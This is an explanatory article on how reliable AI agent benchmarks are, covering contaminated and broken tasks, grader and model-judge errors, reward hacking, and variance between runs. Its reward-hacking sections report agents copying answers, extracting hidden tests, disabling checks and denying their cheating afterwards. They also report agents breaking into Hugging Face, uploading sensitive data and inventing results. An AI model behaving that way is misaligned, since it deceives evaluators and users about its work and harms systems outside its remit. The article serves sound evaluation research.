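OpenAI also found evidence of the opposite error, in which contamination inflates scores. A benchmark is contaminated when a model has seen its tasks or solutions in training. This is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because its tasks come from public projects, whose code many AI developers train on. Brand and Denain add that half the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and that nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

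The first sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning includes the remark that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, which is knowledge of the project's later history.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, over up to 15 turns, to see how much they could recall. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Every model tested could recall details like these for at least some tasks.

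In the formula, contamination changes $b$ for some agents and not for others. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` will pass a test that rejects correct patches from models that don't. Two equally skilled models can then get different scores because of what was in their training data. OpenAI reports that models which had seen the problems were more likely to succeed, but doesn't estimate how many points this added. The transcripts it published are selected examples of strong recall, so they show that contamination exists but not how much of an 80% score it accounts for.

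OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Under the same questioning, models had shown fewer and milder cases of recall on SWE-bench Pro, and none had reproduced a complete repair.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Pro

Later in 2026, OpenAI retracted that advice. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports its audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process confirmed 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that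 about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Unlike the 59.4%, this is an estimate for the whole public set. It could still be too low, because nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same scrutiny. The filter examined failed attempts among other things, so it was probably better at finding tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work.

Even so, the audit found that some correct patches fail because the tests are too strict or the task descriptions are incomplete, as on SWE-bench Verified. It also found tests that let unfinished work pass because they check too little of the requested feature. The engineers flagged this second problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the AI investigators in 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews.

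Models pass some broken tasks, so these tasks do not simply lower everyone's score. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks are sound by one count and 482 by the other. At least 56 of its passes, and perhaps more than 100, must come from tasks that reviewers called broken. Some of those may be unfinished patches that passed because the tests checked too little, and others may be good patches that happened to match a hidden requirement.

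OpenAI attributes these problems to where the tasks come from. Developers write issues and tests for colleagues who can ask questions and read the discussion, so the issues and tests often don't form a self-contained task. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. That would cost more, and the history of SWE-bench Verified, for which three experts reviewed every candidate task, suggests that expert attention alone isn't enough.

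### Correct work that graders of computer-use agents reject

A computer-use agent operates websites and desktop programs through the screen. Its grader typically compares text, a web address or the machine's final state with what the benchmark's makers expected. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 runs that such graders had marked as failures on five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken.

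The mistakes varied with the grading method. WebArena grades answers mostly by comparing text, and it wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs, including one where the agent had correctly listed the five forum posts that recommended a single book. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where 5 of 23 runs met obstacles such as dead search engines or CAPTCHAs. One OSWorld task was about the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The researchers found no errors in 24 runs on WorkArena, whose grader checks specific records in a business database, but with so few runs the true error rate could still be several per cent.

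The 57 OSWorld runs came from the revised OSWorld-Verified, but the grader had still rejected 8 of them that were correct because they took an unexpected route. Repairing a benchmark reduces the errors its maintainers know about, but new agents keep finding solutions that nobody anticipated.

If an agent scored 40% on a benchmark where 10.7% of failures were false, about six of its 60 failures per 100 tasks would really be successes. Its true success rate would then be about 46% if none of its passes were false. But Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they have no estimate of how many passes were false. About six false passes per 100 tasks would bring the true rate back to about 40%, and more would lower it further.

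### Models as judges

A language model acting as judge can recognise a correct answer in unexpected wording, which makes it an obvious remedy for rigid text matching. It also has an error rate of its own. Evaluators usually estimate this by comparing its verdicts with people's, and raw agreement can flatter it. If two judges each mark 90% of runs as failures at random, they will agree 82% of the time without looking at anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

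$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

where $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Caban cites an experiment by Gurram that compared several automated graders with two human annotators. Substring matching agreed with the annotators at practically chance level, with a kappa of 0.049. A single GPT-4o-mini judge did much better, at 0.567, but still fell well short of the 0.835 between the two annotators. A panel of three models reached only 0.432.

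The audit by Dong and colleagues is a useful test of model judges because both models and people reviewed the runs. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model reviewed all 150 runs and agreed on 92.7% of the verdicts, a kappa of 0.71. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models had disagreed. On this harder set, the people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59, but with the models at only 0.19 to 0.32. The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the people, although the choice of hard cases exaggerates the difference.

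The estimate of wrong verdicts also depended on who was judging. On those 104 runs, Claude judged 7.7% of the recorded failures to be wrong verdicts, GPT-5.5 and one human group 13.5%, and the other human group 20.2%. The headline figure of 15.3% combines these opinions by agreement and majority vote, so its confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Both models also detected fewer false fails when Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots the agent had seen. GPT-5.5's count fell from 14 to 8, and Claude's fell from 10 to 6.

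Model judges make some systematic errors. Caban lists studies in which judges favoured output from their own model or model family, and one on toxic language in which their agreement with people varied between dialects. Favouring their own family can directly distort rankings, because it gives some agents a higher $a$ than others. Caban recommends using judges from at least two companies, which should dilute a preference for one family but won't correct mistakes that all the models share.

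Many researchers don't report how well their judges perform. Of 55 papers that Caban examined, 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance. He selected the papers to illustrate different problems, and a few involved no rating, so this proportion isn't an estimate for the whole field.

### Can validity rates be multiplied?

Tasks, simulated customers and judges can all be faulty in the same evaluation. Caban proposes a way to combine the damage:

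$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

Here $V_1$ stands for how well the tasks represent the intended ability, $V_2$ for how closely simulated users match real ones, and $V_3$ for how well the judge agrees with an independent standard. If the three layers lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the "valid signal", the product is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, so 42% of the signal remains.

The formula does assume that the layers fail independently, and Caban says so. He presents it as a conceptual bound and "not a proved theorem". A simple count shows what the assumption does. Suppose 20 tasks out of 100 have bad instructions, and the grader goes wrong on 20. If these faults are independent, about 64 tasks escape both. If they fall on the same 20 tasks, 80 escape, and if they never coincide, 60 do. For two layers, all that is certain is

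$$\max(0,\ V_1 + V_2 - 1) \le V \le \min(V_1, V_2)$$

so the product is not an upper limit when faults overlap. Overlap is quite likely, because a vague task is also a hard one to write a grader for, and the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro often gave one task several labels. Caban is more concerned with the opposite risk. If one company's models write the tasks, play the customers and judge the results, they may share biases that separate measurements of each layer would miss. That is a good reason to distrust the individual estimates, but it doesn't rescue the multiplication.

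The figures Caban puts into the formula are also flawed. For SWE-bench he sets $V_1$ at 0.59, using the 41% of the Lite leaderboard that added tests changed, which he misattributes to Verified. The figure for Verified was 24.4%. Neither percentage is a rate of faulty tasks, since one bad patch can move several agents up or down. For τ-bench's shop tasks he uses 0.62, because a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks. That agent passes only 6% of the shop tasks, which would make $V_1$ 0.94.

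Caban bases $V_2$ on an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real ones on τ-bench's shop tasks. With simulated customers, estimates of agents' success were off by 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Caban converts these into 0.88 and 0.80. For the first group, correcting $V_1$ alone raises the product of the first two layers from 0.55 (a nearly useless test) to 0.83 (a fairly good one).

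$V_3$ has no value for most of these benchmarks, so Caban doesn't calculate a total for any of the benchmarks he discusses. A grader made of code always gives the same answer the same grade, even when the grade is wrong. His example is a grader that looks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France, and so accepts an answer that says Paris is not the capital.

An evaluator can measure the combined effect of broken tasks and grading errors directly, without multiplying separate estimates. People check a random sample of finished runs, including both passes and failures, against what each task was meant to require. The resulting $f$ and $g$ count each wrong verdict once, whichever faults caused it. Testing whether simulated customers behave like real ones requires running the agent with real customers.

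## What happens to a score when the agent takes shortcuts?

An agent that can't repair a program may still pass the test by finding the developers' repair and copying it. Raising the score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking, though many evaluators call it cheating. Unlike errors caused only by a badly written test, reward hacking also depends on what the agent looks for, so the same test can become less accurate as agents become more resourceful.

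### Why agents find shortcuts

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Suppose honest work passes the grader on 30% of attempts and copying a misplaced answer file passes on 90%. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, honest work averages 0.3 and copying averages 0.9, so training favours copying. The developer's preference for honest work affects training only to the extent that the grader's scores reflect it.

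*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to add excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. More training doesn't necessarily fix this problem. The paper cites experiments by Pan and colleagues in four domains, where stronger optimisation could raise the measured reward while worsening performance on the intended objective.

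An agent has many more ways to exploit a test than a model that can only choose between four answers. NIST singles out the ability to write and run code because it lets an agent interact with its surroundings so flexibly. An agent with internet access can also look up what others have published about the task.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman divide the shortcuts they found in NIST's test records into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough or a later version of the code it is meant to fix. In grader gaming, the agent scores well without doing the task, for example by disabling the checks its work should satisfy. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor that reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks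 without solving any tasks.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, Sol used its interim submissions to extract information about hidden tests. On another, it obtained hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

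METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs with shortcuts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model as capable as Sol. Counting those runs as successes removed failures that would have lowered the estimate, so the fitted time horizon was far longer than the tasks in the suite.

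METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's usual rule would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. That ranking still depends on how METR treats cheating.

METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, so the independent evaluator relied partly on the developer's own results. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

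### What each scoring rule assumes

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It succeeds without shortcuts in 50, fails without shortcuts in 20, and passes by taking shortcuts in 30. Its success rate is 50% if the evaluator counts the shortcut runs as failures, 71% (50 out of 70) if the evaluator discards them, and 80% if the evaluator counts them as successes.

What most readers want to know is how often the agent would have succeeded without the shortcuts. Let $s$ be the share of those 30 runs that it would have completed honestly. Then

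$$\text{honest success rate} = \frac{50 + 30s}{100}$$

Counting shortcuts as failures gives the honest rate only if $s = 0$, meaning the agent could not have done any of those tasks properly. Counting them as successes gives the honest rate only if $s = 1$, and discarding them does so only if $s = 5/7$, the agent's success rate on the other 70 runs.

That last assumption is doubtful, because an agent may turn to a shortcut only after honest work has failed. On a protein-design task in CheatBench, a checker rejected seven of Claude Opus 5's designs before the agent went looking for a colleague's. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not look at or copy the colleague's work, then opened the file in its next action. If shortcuts cluster on the hardest tasks, discarding the runs that contain them makes the agent look better than it is.

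But agents also take shortcuts on tasks they can do. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode (2026) ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty security puzzles from the benchmark Cybench. In each puzzle, the agent has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden string, called a flag. Solutions to these puzzles are online, and the agents had web search. The researchers ran each model on each puzzle three times, once with no instruction about cheating, once with a plain instruction not to cheat, and once with a severe instruction that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

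With no instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 puzzles, but only 8 without any sign of a shortcut. Counting the other 11 passes as failures gives it a score of 35%, and counting them as successes gives it 83%. Discarding every run in which it tried a shortcut leaves only those 8, for a score of 100%. With the plain instruction, it solved 20 puzzles (87%) without any sign of a shortcut, and with the severe one it solved 14 (61%). Both are well above the 35% it scored with no instruction when shortcuts counted as failures.

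Opus 4.8 is an extreme case. Across all 22 models, runs with shortcut attempts fell from 167 with no instruction to 43 with the severe one, while honest solutions rose from 132 to 174. If nothing else changed, about one in three of the runs that no longer involved shortcuts became an honest success. With an $s$ of one third, the agent with 100 runs would score 60%, between its scores under the failure rule and the discard rule. This estimate is rough because each combination ran only once and some agents may have hidden their shortcuts better under the severe instruction.

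METR's rule is conservative if METR has caught every shortcut, and it gives developers no reason to tolerate shortcuts. Any shortcuts METR missed are still counted as honest successes, so even the lowest score could be too high. To learn $s$ for a particular agent, an evaluator has to close the loophole and run the tasks again.

### When a shortcut changes the score

An agent may read a hidden file and then solve the task without using it. Shao and colleagues therefore call a score misleading only if the test exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. The second condition isn't met if the agent never opened the answer file, and the third isn't met if a copied answer scored zero.

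Where a comparison exists, they measure the inflation as

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

where $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it. If shortcut runs all score 1 and the agent would have earned an honest 1 on a share $s$ of them, their average gap is $1 - s$.

Shao and colleagues applied the test to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks but could calculate $G$ for only five cases. The gaps ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1 is full marks. The gap of 1.00 came from an empty submission that a faulty grader accepted, which required no shortcut from the agent. The gap of 0.62 came from a test that the researchers had built to study this kind of failure, and the makers of another benchmark had already reported two more of the five.

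In the remaining case, Frontier Science, agents are meant to derive scientific results but can find the source papers online. Runs that closely matched a source paper averaged 0.850, while the others averaged 0.403. The difference of 0.447 is large, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways. These results do not support a claim that benchmark scores in general are inflated by at least 0.45.

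The audit's rates of misleading runs need similar care. The highest rate was 67.0%, among 494 Frontier Science runs that had all passed. The rate for SWE-bench Verified was 21.7%, but Shao and colleagues chose those 106 runs because they looked suspicious, as they did on four other benchmarks. Five of the groups they audited had no misleading runs.

GPT-5.5, a language model, judged the runs, and the researchers then checked its citations against the records. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, it caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest derivations. Where copying is this common, missed cases outnumber false alarms, so 67.0% may be too low. The judge's false-alarm rate must be lower where shortcuts are rare, since it flagged none of 300 runs on one internal software test. If it wrongly flagged one honest run in six there, it would be nearly useless.

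### How common are shortcuts?

Published estimates of cheating range from less than 1% to more than 75%. Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in 0.3% of NIST's Cybench records. Kouremetis and colleagues report that an earlier audit, Meerkat, found cheating in 3.4% of successful Cybench runs, while they found it in 37.1% of passes.

The UK's AI Security Institute looked for attempts to cheat on its security tests, whether or not they succeeded. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined made such attempts. The rates over 475 runs per model included 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Nine agents received overall scores between 11% and 78% on CheatBench, which plants opportunities to cheat.

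| Source | Test | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench, past records | Successes found to be due to cheating | All runs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Cybench | Successes by finding published solutions or overwriting tests | Successful runs | 3.4% |
| AISI | Its own security tests, with rules | Detected attempts | All runs | 9.1% and 14.1% for two models |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 23 Cybench puzzles, web search, no rule | Passes with any sign of cheating | Passes | 37.1% |
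| Phan and colleagues | Planted opportunities in ten kinds of task | Mostly attempts | Average of ten category scores | 11% to 78% |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of denominator. The 37.1% is 78 of the 210 passes. As a share of all 506 runs, those 78 are 15.4%, which is the figure to compare with NIST's 0.3%. Counting failed attempts as well raises the rate in this one experiment to 33.0% of runs.

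The gap between 15.4% and 0.3% still needs explaining. Kouremetis and colleagues used newer models, gave them web search and did not forbid looking up the answers. They also counted a search as cheating if the query named the puzzle or its competition, even if the agent never downloaded a solution. Under the three-link test, such a search may show that the agent used a shortcut, but not that the shortcut earned the pass. Their claim that cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, from 2 honest passes to 10, is therefore too strong as a statement about ability. The same model solved 9 puzzles honestly when told not to cheat.

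NIST's figure is probably too low, and Hamin and Edelman call it a lower bound. They counted only cheating that they found and that produced a success. Their rates varied between tests, from 0.1% for one type of shortcut on SWE-bench Verified to 4.8% on an internal security benchmark, where agents crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

CheatBench measures how readily an agent takes a shortcut that was deliberately left for it. Each environment implies that the agent should do its own work, for instance by presenting the task as a job interview, but also contains a planted clue that leads to forbidden help. An agent that finds the clue is counted as cheating only if it follows it.

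On some tasks, honest work can almost never pass. The jigsaw checker rejects the correct number of pieces and accepts only a planted number, and in the drawing competition every valid entry stays in sixth place. These designs suit Phan and colleagues' aim of seeing what agents do when honest work gets difficult, but they make the results a poor estimate of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks they can complete.

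The overall scores also hide large differences between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest overall score, never cheated in five of the ten categories but cheated on 62% of the mathematics tasks. GPT-6 Sol never cheated in software engineering but always cheated in creative writing. One of the ten categories, sycophancy, measures how far the agent's probability estimates move towards the user's opinion rather than how often it cheats.

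The harness and the wording of the instructions also change the rates. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% with its maker's harness and 96.6% with a general-purpose one. In a separate chess test, the original instructions said that the evaluators wanted to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess programs, which it could not do by its own play. Phan and colleagues replaced that sentence with one about its "chess ability with other players". GPT-6 Astra's use of a forbidden chess engine then fell from 90% of games to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but Astra's fall is too large to be chance.

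All these estimates depend on someone detecting the shortcut, and asking the agent afterwards is not a reliable way to do that. The models AISI questioned did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Telling agents not to cheat

Plain instructions not to cheat work surprisingly well. Kouremetis and colleagues found signs of cheating in 14.7% of passes with a plain instruction, down from 37.1%, and in 5.9% with a severe one. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to their tasks, the overall score fell from 47.4% to 2.8% for Astra, from 46.0% to 13.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 36.7% to 17.0% for Muse Spark 1.3.

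Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%. When the added sentence told it to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, its score rose slightly, to 79.6%. An instruction that fixes the problem for one agent may do little for another, so evaluators still have to check the runs.

Instructions may also suppress some shortcuts more than others. Under the severe instruction in the Cybench experiment, runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which agents looked for the answer in the test infrastructure rose from 15 to 20. That increase could be chance, but it is clearer that the instruction failed to reduce this behaviour, which it explicitly forbade. Isolating the answers from the agent would prevent the behaviour whether or not the agent followed the instruction.

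In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that models now follow instructions so closely that guardrails like "Do your own work" can be effective, but that imprecise wording can have unintended consequences. For example, a ban on looking anything up might stop a programming agent from reading the documentation it needs.

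Such a warning makes sense in a test of ability, since it discourages behaviour that would obscure the result. But in a test of how the agent behaves in ordinary use, it can make the agent look safer than it is, because few users think to add one. Phan and colleagues leave the prohibition implicit on most of their tasks for this reason.

### Can a shortcut count as ability?

Defeating a test can take considerable skill, so if a score is supposed to cover everything an agent can do, counting the shortcut as a failure leaves out evidence of capability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anyone assessing what those agents could do to a computer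 network should count the break-in as evidence of ability.

A score earned through shortcuts is not evidence that an agent has the skill the evaluation was testing. Sol's horizon of over 270 hours would mean that it could complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. Extracting the answer to a shorter task doesn't show that Sol can do this, and extraction won't work on a task whose answer nobody has written down. Evaluators can report successes achieved without shortcuts separately from those that relied on them. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend something similar, a "solve rate" that counts only clean passes, reported alongside the usual pass rate.

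A second objection is that many so-called cheats broke no rule. In some Cybench runs, the researchers gave the agents a search tool and never told them not to look for solutions. It seems unfair to call those agents dishonest, but the score still doesn't measure their ability to exploit a weakness. NIST likewise judges a measurement's validity only by whether the solution went against the evaluator's intent, and treats the agent's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue. It adds that a loophole makes comparisons unfair because it penalises models that keep to the intended task.

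The same action can be good work in one setting and cheating in another. A client who wants a bug fixed will usually be pleased if the agent finds an existing fix, but an interviewer testing how a candidate reasons will not. A shortcut that disables a program's checks harms even the client, who ends up with a faulty program that appears to have passed.

Transformer reports that OpenAI attributes Sol's behaviour partly to "overeagerness to complete the task" and partly to reading instructions too permissively. OpenAI simulated the model's deployment using real coding tasks from its own employees. In about one task in 400, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service or inventing research results. At that rate, 10,000 such tasks would produce about 25 incidents. This category is broader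 than reward hacking, and the rate is far lower than in most tests that invite shortcuts.

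## What does an average success rate hide?

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times, and each succeeds on 80% of its attempts. Agent A always solves the same eight tasks and never solves the other two. Agent B solves each task 80% of the time, with no pattern to its failures. A benchmark that reports only the average success rate gives both agents the same score.

Repeated attempts at each task tell them apart. pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^5 is the chance that all five succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, add outcome consistency, which measures how far repeated attempts at a task end the same way:

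$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed. A task scores 1 if its attempts all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | over 0.999 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

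Agent B's figures come from $1 - 0.2^5$, $0.8^5$ and $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2$. Agent A's figures stay at 0.80 however many attempts it gets, because it always fails the same two tasks and passes the rest.

Either agent can be the better choice. If the owner can check the work and retry failed tasks, agent B will eventually finish everything. But if the owner can identify the two tasks that agent A fails, a person can do those and agent A will complete the rest. The owner can't divide the work this way with agent B, because it might fail on any task.

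### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators don't know an agent's true chance of success on a task, so they estimate both measures from recorded runs. Suppose an agent has attempted a task $n$ times and succeeded $c$ times. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the standard estimators, which evaluators then average over all tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

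The term $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ runs. The first formula is the share of those choices in which at least one run succeeded, and the second is the share in which every run did. If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, there are 120 ways to choose three of them. All three failed in only one of those choices, so pass@3 is 0.99, and all three succeeded in 35, so pass^3 is 0.29. Cubing the observed 70% would give 0.34 for pass^3, and this method overestimates on average. Both estimators need at least $k$ runs of each task, so a benchmark that runs each task once can't be used to estimate either measure for $k$ above 1.

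pass@k suits work where attempts are cheap, a failed attempt does no damage, and someone or something can recognise the good result. Writing code against a thorough set of tests can meet all of these conditions. Issuing refunds can't, because a second attempt doesn't undo a wrong payment.

pass^k suits a task that recurs and has to come out right every time, such as a nightly reconciliation of accounts. It also suits a shop where many customers bring the same request. But it doesn't give the chance of serving any five customers in a row without a mistake. If five customers each bring a request picked at random from the ten tasks, both agents serve all five correctly about 33% of the time. Agent A's advantage in pass^5 appears only when the same request repeats.

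The two measures can differ widely. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview, an open model trained for software repair, on SWE-bench Verified. With the scaffold used in its training, it solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%, so it solved about half the tasks at least once in five attempts but fewer than one in six every time. The larger model Devstral-2 was steadier with a minimal scaffold, averaging 63.5% with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. That steadiness also depended on the setup. With the other scaffold and no deliberate randomness, allowing five attempts raised Devstral-2's success rate by 24.9 points, the largest gain in the study.

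### How much scores change between runs

Those results come from 60,000 trajectories. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models, two scaffolds and two settings for randomness, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A developer who ran one of these agents only once could have published any of its ten scores.

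One of the settings was a temperature of zero, at which a model should always choose its most likely next token (a word or part of a word), making every run identical. Runs can still differ because the order in which computers round and add numbers, and the way providers batch requests, slightly change the model's calculations. The model Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% at this setting with one scaffold. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4% with the other scaffold, so trying to make an agent repeatable can lower its success rate.

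Small differences grow because each step depends on what came before. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, but then one run planned to search for the relevant class and the other planned to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and produced a working fix.

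An agent's average success rate can stay stable while the tasks it solves change from run to run. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early GPT-4 agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The agent solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks in each run (about 54 tasks), but its pass@6, the share of tasks solved in at least one of the six runs, was 32.7% (98 tasks). It therefore solved many tasks in some runs and failed them in others.

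On tests with partial credit, a model's score on the same task can vary widely between runs. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in online business software, the same model scored 0 in one run and 0.679 in another, although the software started in the same state. On another task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 and later 0.10. Its best score matched Claude Opus's best, so a ranking by best run would have tied the two models. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such swings are.

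The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on the difference they hope to detect. If an agent's score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, detecting a true difference of $\delta$ between two agents takes about

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of the whole benchmark for each agent. The two constants correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The median $\sigma$ in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues was 1.5 points, which means nine runs per agent for a two-point difference and 36 for a one-point difference. At that $\sigma$, two single runs of an unchanged agent would differ by two points or more about a third of the time. A ten-point improvement, on the other hand, is usually clear from one run of each agent.

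### Runs of the same task are not independent

A standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. For a success rate $p$ over $n$ independent results, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If agents A and B each attempt the ten tasks five times, each has 50 runs, and this formula gives a standard error of 5.7 percentage points for both.

For agent A that figure is much too small as a guide to other tasks of the same kind. Its second attempt at a task only repeats the first result, so 50 runs contain no more information than ten. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.16/10}$, or 12.6 points. For agent B, which finds all tasks equally hard, 5.7 points is correct. Real agents fall between these extremes because their results cluster by task. Evaluators can allow for this by averaging the runs of each task first, and then computing

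$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the task averages and $T$ is the number of tasks.

This calculation assumes that the reader wants to know how the agents would perform on similar tasks, not only on the ones in the test. On the same ten tasks, agent A's score would never change, while agent B's score on a single run would have a standard error of 12.6 points. Extra runs reduce the uncertainty from variation between runs but do little to reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. DeepSWE-preview's 34.4% success rate had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error on these 500 tasks to about 0.5 points, but the standard error for similar tasks falls only from about 2.1 to 1.6.

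When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task. A task that is hard for both lowers both scores, so taking the difference on each task removes much of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions is only one way to test an agent's reliability. Rabanser and colleagues found four recurring concerns in how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other industries assess systems whose failures can kill people: consistency (whether a system behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it keeps working when conditions change), predictability (whether it can identify when it is likely to fail), and safety (how much damage its failures do). They then defined twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

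| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of a task end the same way |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use each type of action equally often |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same sequence |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and other resource use vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail |
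| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats and tool names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy kept when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Squared error of the stated confidence |
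| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm | Mildness of the violations that occur |

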